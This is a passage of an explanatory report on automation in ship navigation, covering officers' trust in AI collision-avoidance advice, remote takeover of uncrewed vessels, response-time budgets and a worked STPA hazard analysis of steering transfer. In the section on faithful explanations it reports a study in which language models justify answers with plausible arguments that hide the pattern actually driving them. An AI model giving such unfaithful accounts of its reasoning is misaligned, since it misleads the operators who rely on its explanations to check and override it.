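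Most participants found the output easy to understand. On a five-point scale, they tended to disagree that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable (median 2) but were neutral about positive statements of trust (median 3). Trust was almost identical in the two scenarios. Participants mostly said the assistant had not changed what they intended to do.

That last answer may not show that they were healthily independent, because their own decisions generally matched the correct ones before they saw the assistant's advice, which left it little to change. The explanations were also rather poor. An officer cannot tell from a score for "rudder" which ship is dangerous or how far away it will pass. The questions about explanations measured at least three different things, so the answers cannot be combined into a single score for explanation quality.

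The written comments are more informative. Participants thought an assistant could save time and give young officers confidence. They also worried that junior officers would stop learning to judge traffic, and that jamming, spoofing or a failed sensor would lead to wrong advice. "The OOW [officer of the watch] would stop thinking by himself," one wrote. This participant was judging a system seen only in pictures, but Bainbridge described the same danger in 1983.

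### Does explaining add work?

Reading an explanation takes time that an officer avoiding a collision may not have. The four officers in the contrastive study gave unfavourable answers when asked how the explanations affected their ability to react quickly. Jose and colleagues interpret this as extra workload, although they did not measure workload directly. One officer ignored the explanation in the simplest scenario because the planned path was clear enough. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved.

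The 34 navigators in van de Merwe's experiment reported no significant change in workload. In the 2022 review, only two experiments found an increase, and several found a reduction. Information on a screen can save effort if the operator would otherwise have to work it out or remember it.

Jose and colleagues suggest providing explanations on demand. That would reduce clutter, but an officer has to suspect a problem before asking about it. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had no reason to ask about their position, because it looked normal. A sensible compromise would be to always display a one-line reason (the ship to avoid, the predicted distance and the limit) and show comparisons with other manoeuvres only on request.

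In the worked encounter, the officer has about six minutes, which is enough time to read the reason, question it and start the 30° turn. When the ships are only a mile apart, even a good explanation might distract the officer.

### Do explanations make wrong advice persuasive?

A more serious objection is that giving a reason makes advice sound better whether or not the advice is correct. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people used AI to judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer both when it was right and when it was wrong.

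*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports the closest maritime test. Psychology students steered a ship on a simple computer display, with a decision aid that recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. In the first experiment, 72 students completed 40 encounters each. The aid gave the wrong direction in 4 of the 32 encounters that required a turn. The students knew the aid was imperfect, but not how often it failed.

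Before starting, participants learned that the aid took account of passing distance, efficiency and the collision rules. In an earlier version of the experiment, the aid had ignored the rules, and students were reluctant to follow its recommendations to turn left, which the rules discouraged. The new group followed 61 per cent of correct left-turn recommendations, up from 48 per cent in the earlier version, and 68 per cent of wrong recommendations, down from 85 per cent.

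Both changes are improvements, and they suggest that a brief account of how a system works may help more than a running commentary. But the comparison is between separate groups in separate studies, and the aid had changed as well as the instructions, so some of the improvement may have come from better advice.

The second experiment tested one kind of explanation on its own, the aid's confidence in each recommendation. All 56 students received the same recommendations, but only half saw the confidence. The aid was now wrong in 8 of the 32 encounters that required a turn, mostly the difficult ones.

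| Difficulty | Displayed confidence | Correct recommendations | Recommendations followed, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 9 of 9 | 80.6% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 8 of 11 | 73.4% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 7 of 12 | 64.3% |

The confidence figures made no significant difference to how often students followed the advice. Students who saw them followed 76.2 per cent of the correct advice and 60.6 per cent of the wrong advice, while the others followed 74.5 and 51.3 per cent. The nine-point gap for wrong advice could easily be chance, though it is also consistent with the display making bad advice more persuasive. With so few students, the results are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 8 points in how often they followed wrong advice to an increase of about 26.

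The design of the display may explain why it had so little effect. The aid's real accuracy ranged from 58 per cent on hard problems to 100 per cent on easy ones, but its displayed confidence ranged only from 65 to 80 per cent. Students therefore had little reason to treat advice marked 67 per cent very differently from advice marked 77 per cent. This confidence display did not help in the experiment, but one that reflected the aid's real accuracy might do better.

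The "wrong" turn was not necessarily the more dangerous one, because the researchers defined the best turn by a combination of distance, efficiency and the rules. On trials where the advice was wrong by this definition, students who followed it passed the other ship at an average of 56 to 58 pixels on the screen, while those who rejected it passed at about 21. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether explanations lead people into collisions.

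However, Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment with military unmanned vehicles in which greater transparency helped people accept correct plans and reject incorrect ones. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance on AI in maze puzzles when they made the AI's answer much easier to check.

These studies probably disagree largely because some explanations are easier to check than others. An officer cannot check "This is the safest course", but can test a prediction such as "15° gives 1.35 miles" in a few seconds on the many radars with a trial manoeuvre function, which calculates the effect of a turn before the ship makes it. An explanation should also give the reasons against the proposal, which the method of Jose and colleagues leaves out.

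### Do explanations describe what the system calculated?

An explanation can be clear and easy to check but still wrong about how the system reached its decision. This risk is smallest for a planner that adds up separate costs, because the explanation can use the same numbers as the decision. But even this kind of explanation can be incomplete. In Johansen's original planner, the collision cost depended on distance, how soon a danger would arise and how fast the ships were closing, so a message that gives only the distance will occasionally leave out the factor that determined the decision.

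To explain a learned policy, engineers often train a second, simpler model to imitate it and then explain the simpler model. Vilde Gjærum and colleagues (2021) did this for software that had learned to dock a ship. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has pointed out that if the simpler model always agreed with the original, the original would be unnecessary, and that where they disagree, the explanation describes a decision the system did not make.

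Other methods highlight the inputs that seem to have mattered most. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several of these methods on image-recognition networks by replacing their trained settings with random ones. Some methods produced much the same highlights as before, so those highlights could not have depended on what the networks had learned.

*Navigation-GPT* (2025) describes a language model trained to interpret navigation data and recommend manoeuvres that comply with the COLREGs. Such a model can write a convincing reason for a turn, but that reason is also generated text and may not be why the model recommended the turn. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, and they justified these answers with plausible arguments that hardly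 ever mentioned the pattern.

None of these studies tested a ship's collision-avoidance system, so they do not show how often its explanations would be false. They do suggest a practical test. If an explanation attributes a turn to a particular ship, an engineer can delete that ship from the simulated traffic and rerun the software. If the software orders the same turn, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete.

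A faithful explanation can also repeat bad data. Suppose the westbound ship in the example is making 8 knots, but the system uses 12. The officer reads the software's actual result, that a 30° turn will give a passing distance of 1.96 miles. The true distance would be 1.42 miles, which is inside the limit. Checking the calculation on the radar would not reveal the error if the radar used the same wrong speed. The officer would need to know where the speed came from, or take bearings of the other ship by eye.

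### What accident investigators would need

Simulator experiments cannot show how often opaque AI advice contributes to real accidents. The official investigations, from the *Royal Majesty* to the *Manawanui*, cannot show this either, because none of those crews was acting on an AI's advice.

To determine whether an AI navigation assistant's advice contributed to an accident, an investigator would need to know what the system recommended, which data it used and what explanation the officer saw. The IMO's 2012 standard for voyage data recorders requires them to store radar and ECDIS images, but it predates most of these assistants and does not specifically require a record of their advice. If the assistant has its own screen, the recorder may capture only what the officers said about it. The investigator might then be unable to tell whether the officer had followed bad advice or ignored good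 advice.

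## Remote and uncrewed vessels: when a person must take over

An officer on board who doubts an automated system's choice of manoeuvre can look out of the window and take the wheel, but a person supervising an uncrewed vessel has to assess the situation and take over through cameras and a data link, often after hours of uneventful monitoring.

In July 2025 the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off California when one stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. In a separate test a few weeks earlier, an autonomous boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The captain survived and declined medical attention. Both accounts come from a Reuters investigation that Dawn published in full as *The US Navy is building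 a drone fleet to take on China* (2025).

The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of a black boat approaching a stationary grey one at high speed. Viewers cannot tell from the video whether the black boat had detected the other, or whether anyone had the means to stop it. The account of the towing accident comes from four people familiar with it.

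Much less is known about the causes. A single anonymous source told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Reuters did not identify the program that failed, the commands operators had sent, or the command, if any, that the towed boat was executing. The Navy and the two manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, declined to comment. Two other sources said the Pentagon later paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats. The timing suggests a connection to the accidents, but the Pentagon gave no reason for the pause, and L3Harris defended its product.

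If the anonymous source is right, decision authority was split between two layers of software as well as between people and machines. Whatever made the boat accelerate, its propulsion could still respond while it was under tow. Physically disconnecting the propulsion would have been a simpler precaution, and it would have prevented the accident even if nobody understood the software.

### Two collisions with small uncrewed vessels

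Official investigators have looked more closely at two other accidents. On 10 August 2024, a 14-metre motor yacht on Lake Erie ran into a research vessel less than 5 metres long, which the US science agency NOAA was operating from shore. The collision caused one minor injury and wrecked the research vessel. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) summarises the findings, which the NTSB published in October 2026.

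The research vessel was in "adapted hold", a mode that returned it to preset points whenever it drifted more than about 46 metres away. It could hold its position without help but could not assess or avoid traffic, so a remote pilot had to keep lookout. The pilot was monitoring the vessel passively. The NTSB found passive monitoring insufficient for waters with so many pleasure boats, and concluded that the vessel had effectively had no proper lookout.

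Closer monitoring might not have prevented the accident. The research vessel had no horn, and only about 30 centimetres of its hull showed above the water. The yacht's driver never saw it. Swanson (2026) reports in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding* that the yacht had no AIS, its radar mast was folded down, and its driver was not monitoring the radio. An attentive remote pilot could not have warned the yacht by sound and probably could not have reached it by radio, so the only remaining option was to move the research vessel out of the way.

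The NTSB asked NOAA to match its monitoring to each vessel's actual autonomy, operating mode and location. This is useful because the word "uncrewed" covers both vessels that avoid traffic and vessels that only return to the same spot. The NTSB also asked the Coast Guard for national standards. The Coast Guard had drafted guidance on uncrewed vessels in September 2020 but had still not published it when the NTSB reported.

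The other accident happened on 19 September 2025 in a wind farm off Felixstowe, England. The *Iceni Legend*, a 22-metre vessel taking workers to a turbine, collided with *X18*, an uncrewed survey vessel 4.6 metres long. *X18* sank, and nobody has recovered the wreck. The six people on the *Iceni Legend* were unhurt. MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) gives the facts but no causes. Investigators considered whether the two vessels were visible to each other and could communicate. MAIB is drafting the full report, and until it is published, the accident is not evidence that a takeover failed or that anyone attempted one.

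### From the alert to the ship's response

Suppose an operator ashore is supervising a cargo ship when its cameras pick up an object in the water ahead that the software cannot identify. A successful takeover then has six steps.

The system has to detect that it is nearing the limit of what it can handle and send an alert. The operator has to notice the alert and turn to the right ship's display. The operator then needs situation awareness, which means knowing where the ship is, what is around it, what the automation has been doing and how much time is left. Remote operators cannot feel the ship heel or hear the engine slow down. Lynch, in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, points out that they lack the physical cues they would have on board, which makes them more dependent on the technology.

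The operator then decides what to do, which may take longer if the system has already proposed something else. To give the command, the operator has to take control, send the order and check that the ship has accepted it. The crew of the *John S. McCain* lost most of their time at this step, although they were a few metres from the right console. Finally, the ship has to respond, and a large ship may need several minutes and most of a mile to get clear of an obstacle, so a correct order can still come too late.

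Zhang and colleagues distinguish remote supervision, in which the operator watches and intervenes only when necessary, from remote control, in which the operator steers in real time. Taking over switches the vessel from supervision to control, so remote operators can experience mode confusion, as bridge officers do. The review also divides emergencies into five scenarios by who detects the problem and who acts.

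| Who detects the hazard | What the system proposes | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| The system | A solution that the operator approves | The system |
| The system | A solution that the operator rejects | The operator |
| The system | Nothing | The operator |
| Only the operator | Nothing | The operator |
| Nobody | Nothing | Nobody |

In the top three rows, the operator can rely on an alert. In the fourth, the operator must watch closely enough to notice something the system has missed. The Lake Erie collision belongs in the last row.

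### Constrained autonomy

*Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) makes human takeover a design requirement based on two time values.

The maximum response time, T<sub>MR</sub>, is the longest an operator will need to reach the controls, gain situation awareness and be ready to act. The response deadline, T<sub>DL</sub>, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe without help. Safe operation requires

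T<sub>DL</sub> > T<sub>MR</sub>.

Under constrained autonomy, the system continuously calculates the deadline for a person to take over and calls the operator early enough to meet it. Rødseth and colleagues suggest a maximum response time of roughly one minute for someone who is awake but doing another task, and 20 minutes for crew who are asleep. Each ship function has its own deadline, and the shortest one applies. If the automation could navigate safely for another hour but the engine will overheat in four minutes, the operator must take over within four minutes.

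The automation keeps control while it waits for a person to take over. If no one does so by the deadline, the ship enters a fallback state, such as stopping and holding its position. Rødseth and colleagues call this a "minimum risk condition" because no state is completely safe for a ship at sea. For example, a ship that stops in a busy lane becomes an obstacle to other ships.

The alternative is partial autonomy, in which the automation can operate without help for a while but cannot calculate how long, so the operator has to judge when it is safe to look away. Rødseth (2018), in *Defining Ship Autonomy by Characteristic Factors*, argued that designers should usually avoid this arrangement. However capable the automation is, the operator may have to intervene at short notice, so the ship needs as many people as it would with simpler equipment.

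Constrained autonomy also makes testing easier. Engineers cannot test every situation a ship might meet, but they can set limits, such as a minimum visibility or a maximum number of nearby ships, and test the software thoroughly within them. A person handles the rare situations outside those limits. Rødseth acknowledged that it was not yet clear how easily designers could identify the right limits, particularly for deep learning software, because no one can specify in advance where its abilities end. He also expected the approach to reduce the problems of people falling out of the loop, but he and his team had not tested this.

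The guarantee is only as reliable as the system's knowledge of its own condition. The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot would have had no basis for setting a deadline, because its data showed the ship exactly on track. The deadline also depends on predicting what other ships will do. Rødseth and colleagues note that nobody can generally know how the person steering another ship will act in a complex situation.

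### One operator with one ship, then with three

The following figures are invented, but they show how the rule works. A ship is travelling at 12 knots when it detects an unidentified, stationary object 2 miles ahead. To pass at a safe distance, it has to start turning at least 0.8 miles before the object. That leaves 1.2 miles, so the response deadline is

1.2 ÷ 12 = 0.1 hours, or 6 minutes.

The deadline for a person to take over has to be the last moment at which a turn can still prevent the collision. If impact is 10 minutes away and a turn in the last four minutes would be too late, the person has six minutes to take over and start the turn.

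| Step | Longest time allowed |
|---|---|
| The alert reaches the console | 10 seconds |
| The operator notices it and opens the right display | 20 seconds |
| The operator rebuilds situation awareness | 90 seconds |
| The operator decides what to do | 40 seconds |
| The operator takes control and sends the order | 20 seconds |
| Total | 180 seconds |

The maximum response time is 3 minutes, half the deadline, so one operator can safely supervise this ship.

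Suppose the operator has three such ships, and all three send alerts at once. After sending each order, the operator spends two minutes checking that the ship is turning and will pass clear.

| Ship | Operator starts | Order sent | Operator is free | Result against the 6-minute deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 minutes | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 minutes to spare |
| B | 5 minutes | 8 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 minutes late |
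| C | 10 minutes | 13 minutes | 15 minutes | 7 minutes late |

For *n* ships, the maximum response time in minutes is

T<sub>MR</sub> = 3*n* + 2(*n* − 1),

which gives 13 minutes for three. To meet the requirement at 12 knots, each ship would have to recognise the problem more than 3.4 miles away instead of 2. Slowing to 6 knots would extend the deadline only to 12 minutes, assuming that the ship still needed 0.8 miles to get clear. Adding a second operator would leave one ship waiting eight minutes.

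An operator responsible for three ships can miss deadlines even if all three never call at once. Suppose each ship calls at random, once every ten hours on average, and each call occupies the operator for five minutes. The other two ships then keep the operator busy for 10 minutes in every 600, so about one call in 60 will come while the operator is busy. Three ships would make about 2,630 calls a year, of which about 44 would overlap with another. A call misses its deadline if it waits more than three minutes, which would happen in about two-fifths of the overlaps, or about 18 times a year.

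On these assumptions, the operator handles calls only 2.5 per cent of the time. An operations centre that looked at average workload would conclude that the operator could take on many more ships, and would miss the 18 occasions when a ship had to enter its fallback state. Real calls would also tend to arrive at around the same time, because fog, satellite interference or a fault in shared software could affect the whole fleet within minutes.

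Overseeing several ships is more feasible in the open ocean, where there may be half an hour to deal with a problem. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects one operator to oversee several ships on long ocean crossings. A centre could give an operator three ships in mid-ocean but only one near a port. It would then need a rule for handing the other two to somebody else when one of the three approached land.

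### How long people take

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study of highly automated inland vessels by Shyshova and colleagues, which suggested that a person could need more than 20 seconds to take over, even in simplified scenarios. The person in that study was already at the controls, and taking over from elsewhere on a ship takes much longer.

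*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, September 2025) studies takeover on conventional ships. To a master resting in the cabin, a ship with an officer on watch is already autonomous, because it runs without the master until somebody calls. The study surveyed 47 masters about such calls, and 38 of them had received one in an emergency.

The masters estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest estimates were 10 and 30 minutes, respectively. Experience made almost no difference. For the most stressful call they remembered, they reported taking an average of 3.1 minutes and having 8.1 minutes before it would have been too late.

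Constrained autonomy depends on the slowest response, however reassuring the averages are. A system built around the three-minute average would give too little time to a master who needed ten. Wróbel and colleagues calculated that a container ship travelling at 18 knots covers 1.5 miles in five minutes, the time that 9 of the 47 masters gave for an emergency. The masters also reported these times from memory, and may recall a successful response as faster than it was, and 47 volunteers cannot represent the world's masters.

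The survey's most useful finding for remote operation comes from 37 masters' ratings of how they were alerted in the most stressful calls. They rated both the explanation from the officer on watch and the messages from the bridge equipment.

| Source of information | Effective | Partly effective | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer of the watch | 27 | 9 | 1 |
| Bridge alarms and messages | 18 | 8 | 11 |

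A remote operator would not have to walk to the bridge, but would also not hear an explanation from the officer on watch. An officer can say "he altered course, then altered back, and he isn't answering the radio", while most alarms would indicate only that another ship was too close. An automated system that called for help would have to supply those other details itself, which is a good reason to design its alerts around explanations that navigators can check.

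### Experiments in remote centres

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct experiment. Thirty-two people, some navigators and others experienced video gamers, supervised simulated vessels from a remote station. Each had to intervene twice, once when the automation detected a critical event and gave them control, and once when they had to detect the event and take control themselves.

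The researchers varied five conditions:

| Condition | Alternatives | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Gamer or navigator | Neither group did better overall |
| Time spent monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, but had only minor effects on performance |
| Number of vessels | One or three | Performance was worse with three |
| Time available to act | 20 or 60 seconds | Performance was worse with 20 seconds |
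| Decision support | Available or unavailable | Performance was worse without it |

Supervising three vessels made people worse at handling a critical event, perhaps because they had to divide their attention beforehand. This supports the worry behind the worked example, although in that example the problem is that the ships call at the same time and have to queue.

The experiment stopped at 30 minutes, about the limit Bainbridge gave for effective watching, so the small effect of monitoring time may not hold in the third hour of a night watch or after months without an emergency. The gamers may have the skills for a short intervention on a screen, but their success does not show that they would recognise an unusual hazard that a navigator had met at sea. With 32 participants, each comparison had about 16 people per group, so the experiment could also have missed a modest difference between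 the groups.

An earlier study suggests that some difficulties come from how a centre is put together. In *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* (Man and colleagues, 2018), six participants supervised simulated uncrewed cargo ships using a prototype built on a ship's complete bridge system. The researchers concluded that human-factors problems could remain even when all the components were reliable. A bridge system is designed for someone on the ship, and moving its screens ashore does not replace what that person could see and feel there.

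Man and Persson describe the same shift from direct control to supervision, possibly of several vessels, for operators of electric ro-ro ferries, which carry vehicles that drive on and off. The ferries' short, predictable routes help the software, but they spend much of each trip close to a berth or other traffic, where there is the least time to respond.

Most remote centres still assign one operator to each vessel. Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that one person could reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions. It may still be possible, but a company that proposes this arrangement should have to supply the evidence.

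### Making the fallback state last longer

If people cannot respond faster, engineers can try to give them more time. Christensen and colleagues tested a system that chooses a cautious manoeuvre while the operator is taking over. The system first works out which short paths stay in safe water. A vision-language model, an AI trained on images and text, then uses the camera image to select one of those paths or have the boat hold its position. The operator can override the system at any time with a joystick.

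The model's advantage is that it can respond to the meaning of what it detects. A conventional planner may treat a boat flying a diving flag as an ordinary obstacle and pass close by, even though the flag means there are people in the water. A burning vessel also calls for a wider berth than an intact one.

In tests on 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under ten seconds retained most of the scene understanding of slower ones. The system's choices matched human judgement more closely than simple geometric rules did, and kept the boat farther from fires. The whole sequence, from the alert to the operator's takeover, worked in a trial in a real harbour.

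At 12 knots a vessel travels about 62 metres in ten seconds, so the delay is tolerable in open water but awkward beside a quay. The system used only cameras, and the geometric rules were much simpler than a full collision-avoidance planner, which makes the comparison rather generous. The result is better evidence that the idea is feasible than that it is safe. By the time the operator arrives, the boat has already begun a manoeuvre, so the display has to show what the boat is doing and why. Otherwise the operator uses the time gained to work that out.

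### Can a person supervise a system that rarely needs them?

A person has meaningful control of a system if they have the information, time and practical means to change what it does. Being on the duty roster is not enough. People who design and study autonomous ships disagree about whether a supervisor can have such control when the automation works well for weeks at a time.

Automated ships are suited to human supervision. Rødseth and colleagues point out that most merchant ships move slowly and have more room than cars, so there is often time to call somebody. Ships are also expensive enough to justify paying for a control centre. People can interpret ambiguous situations that software handles badly, including another crew's intentions. In a paper on highly autonomous naval vessels, Frizell (2024) notes that an automated process is usually part of a larger task that still needs some human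 oversight.

The best practical evidence comes from masters, who leave the bridge for hours and take over when called. In Wróbel and colleagues' survey, they usually had several minutes to spare. A master is still considered in control of the ship while asleep.

The case against relying on a person to take over starts from Bainbridge's point that operators get out of practice, and even advocates of human control accept much of it. Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* argues that operators will intervene less often, but that their decisions will probably be more complex, urgent and consequential. That is a strong reason to want a capable person in charge, but people are also likely to do such a job badly. The second officer of the *Crown Princess* had full authority to take over and made the situation much worse.

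Critics can also answer the argument from masters by pointing out that a master can sleep because another qualified officer is awake, looking out of the window and ready to call. Without that officer, the master depends on the automation to detect when it is in difficulty. The masters rated alarms well below a colleague's explanation. They had also spent years on watch before taking command, and remote operators may never get that experience.

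Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish between responding to alerts and watching for problems the system has missed. Responding to an alert about a correctly predicted problem is demanding but feasible if the operator has enough time and practises. Watching for undetected problems requires constant attention, even though operators find them less often as the automation improves. Research on vigilance gives little reason to expect people to sustain that attention.

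A safety case should therefore give the supervisor credit for answering calls but very little for monitoring the screen. If a vessel cannot detect small boats, having a remote operator monitor the cameras is a weak safeguard, as the Lake Erie collision showed. The operator could instead steer the vessel by hand, which would keep their attention on the water, or the owner could add better sensors or keep the vessel away from small boats. Regular simulator exercises would help preserve the skills needed to answer calls, but they would not make an uneventful screen easier to watch.

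### Leaving the bridge empty under set conditions

An intermediate arrangement keeps the crew on board but lets them leave the bridge when conditions are easy. Polaris, Avikus and ABS, a society that certifies ships, are studying this arrangement, which they call a conditional unmanned bridge. Rødseth described a "periodically unmanned bridge" in 2018 as one use of constrained autonomy. On a calm night in the open ocean, the automation would keep watch and call an officer before it reached its limits. The officer would return to the bridge in traffic, bad weather or coastal waters.

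Many ships already run their engines in a similar way at night, with nobody in the engine room and the duty engineer asleep until an alarm sounds. This spares people from watching a quiet screen and keeps someone on board who can look out of the window, feel the ship move and work the controls if the link to shore fails.

The comparison with engine rooms is imperfect, because an engine's builders know the machine and can put sensors where it is likely to fail. The dangers outside a ship include fishing boats without lights, drifting containers and other people's mistakes. When an engine alarm sounds, there is also normally an officer on the bridge to look after the ship while the engineer gets dressed, but if the bridge is empty, the automation has to do that alone.

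The time an officer needs sets the distance at which the automation has to recognise trouble. Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each have a closing speed of 30 knots:

| Officer's maximum response time | Distance closed before the officer is ready |
|---|---|
| 1 minute, awake and near the controls | 0.5 miles |
| 10 minutes, the slowest emergency estimate in the masters' survey | 5 miles |
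| 20 minutes, asleep | 10 miles |

The ship also needs distance to manoeuvre. Radar can usually detect a large ship beyond 10 miles, but a small wooden or plastic boat may not appear until it is much closer. Keeping an officer awake in the next room is therefore far easier to justify than letting them sleep in a cabin, although it saves less labour. If the officer were to sleep, the automation would have to deal with small boats by itself, and the conditions for leaving the bridge would have to reflect how well it did so.

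Before anyone leaves the bridge, companies can test whether the automation calls an officer when one is needed. They could run it with a full watch on the bridge and have the officers record every hazard they noticed that it had not called them about. The number of missed hazards, and how close each one came, would show whether an officer could safely have been elsewhere. A low number of calls would prove little, since a system that misses hazards also makes few calls.

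## A worked hazard analysis of a transfer of control

A trial with a full watch on the bridge can show what an automated ship misses, but only after the ship is built. Engineers can look for unclear authority earlier, during design, when a rule about who steers is still easy to change. The approval process in the 2026 code for autonomous ships includes analyses of this kind.

Many traditional methods, including failure modes and effects analysis, look for components that could fail. Such methods would have been of limited help with the *John S. McCain*, whose steering moved to another station without any known malfunction. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which also covers accidents in which every component meets its specification. An analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, lists the unsafe control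 actions, and works out the scenarios that could lead to those actions.

The example below uses an invented cargo ship with a small crew. An autonomous navigation system normally steers it, but an officer on the bridge or an operator in a remote operations centre can take over.

### Step 1: losses and hazards

A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the ship find unacceptable. For this ship, the losses are death or injury, damage to property, and pollution. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Two are enough here:

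- H1: the ship comes too close to another vessel or a fixed object.
- H2: the ship enters water too shallow for it.

In STPA, "nobody is steering" is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself. An unsteered ship may be safe for an hour in mid-ocean, and an attentive officer at the wheel can still hit a rock. Leveson and Thomas keep causes out of this step because analysts who name them too early tend to overlook others.

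### Step 2: the control structure

A control structure is a diagram of who or what can give orders, and what information they get back. Controllers with more authority are placed higher in the diagram. The table gives the same information for the draft design. A selector passes rudder orders from one station at a time to the steering gear, the machinery that moves the rudder.

| Controller | Orders it can give | Information it receives |
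|---|---|---|
| Bridge officer | Take steering, move the rudder, return steering to the navigation system | View from the bridge, instruments, alerts |
| Remote operator | The same | Camera and radar images, instrument readings and alerts, all over a data link |
| Navigation system | Move the rudder, release steering | Sensor data, replies to its alerts |

When the navigation system nears its limits, it alerts both people. Either can press "acknowledge", which silences the alert in both places, or "take steering".

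The officer and the operator have the same powers, and neither outranks the other. This lets either act without waiting for the other, but Leveson and Thomas warn that parallel controllers can have diffusion of responsibility, in which each leaves a task to the other. The draft has this weakness because it requires a person to respond to an alert but does not specify which one. An engineer could find and correct that omission from the diagram alone.

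Each controller also has a process model, which is its representation of the thing it controls. A person's process model consists of beliefs, while software's consists of stored values, such as a record of which station controls the steering.

### Step 3: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same action can be correct in one situation and wrong in another, so every entry has to include the circumstances.

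| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | U1: The remote operator does not take steering when the navigation system has reached its limits and the officer is away from the controls | H1, H2 |
| Not given | U2: The navigation system does not order a turn when another vessel is on a collision course | H1 |
| Given wrongly | U3: The remote operator takes steering while the officer is turning to avoid a boat | H1 |
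| Given wrongly | U4: The navigation system orders a turn towards a shoal | H2 |
| Wrong time or order | U5: The navigation system releases steering before another station has taken it | H1, H2 |
| Wrong time or order | U6: The officer takes steering too late for a turn to avoid a collision | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | U7: The officer stops turning before the ship is clear of another vessel | H1 |
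| Stopped too soon or applied too long | U8: The navigation system holds the rudder over after the ship has reached its new heading | H1, H2 |

The last type applies only to continuous actions, such as holding the rudder over. It does not apply to "take steering", which is a single command, although that command can still come too late.

Leveson and Thomas say that the four types are provably complete, meaning that every unsafe action will fit one of them. An analyst can still miss a context in which an action would be unsafe. For example, someone who never imagined the officer avoiding an unseen boat would leave out U3.

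Reversing each entry gives a constraint. U5, for example, becomes "the navigation system must not release steering until another station has taken it." The constraint defines what the design must achieve, but the engineers still need to know how it could be violated.

### Step 4: a scenario in which everyone thinks someone else is steering

A loss scenario explains why an unsafe action might occur. The controller may have failed, followed a bad rule, received an unsafe order from another controller, or acted on a process model that did not match reality. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for building these scenarios because new analysts can get stuck at this step.

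For U5, suppose the specification requires the navigation system to release steering once a person has responded to its alert. The programmers count pressing "acknowledge" as a response. One night the ship enters fog in a narrow channel, the alert sounds, and the remote operator acknowledges it to stop the noise.

| Controller | Information | Conclusion | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation system | Somebody acknowledged the alert | A person has the steering | It stops sending rudder orders |
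| Remote operator | An officer is on the bridge | The officer has the steering | The operator turns to another ship |
| Bridge officer | The display reads "acknowledged ashore" | The remote operator has the steering | The officer looks for traffic |

The rudder stays where it was, and nobody is steering. No component has failed, and both people have drawn a reasonable conclusion. The alert has stopped, so nothing prompts either of them to check.

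A calculation shows how quickly the design would have to expose the mistake. Suppose the ship is making 12 knots and should turn in 0.4 miles. A shoal lies 0.5 miles beyond the turning point, and the ship needs 0.2 miles to turn clear of it. The time left for a person to start the turn is

(0.4 + 0.5 − 0.2) ÷ 12 = 0.058 hours, or 3.5 minutes.

If the remote operator needs up to 3 minutes to take over, a warning has to sound within 30 seconds of the last rudder order. The scenario therefore leads to these requirements:

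- Acknowledging an alert must never transfer steering.
- The navigation system must keep steering until the steering gear confirms that it is following another station. If nobody takes over by the deadline, the ship must enter a fallback state.
- If the steering gear receives no valid orders, an alarm must sound at every station within 30 seconds, and only taking the steering may silence it.

Engineers can test all three requirements in a simulator by having both people acknowledge the alert without taking control. The second requirement works only if the alert comes early enough, because a system that has already passed its limits may steer badly while it waits.

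### A takeover in the middle of a turn

For U3, suppose the officer sees an unlit fishing boat, takes the steering and turns to starboard. The data link loses the message about the transfer, so the remote operator's screen still shows the navigation system in control. The cameras do not show the boat. The operator sees the ship leaving its route for no apparent reason, concludes that the automation has malfunctioned, and takes the steering. The wheel ashore is centred, so the rudder centres too and the turn stops.

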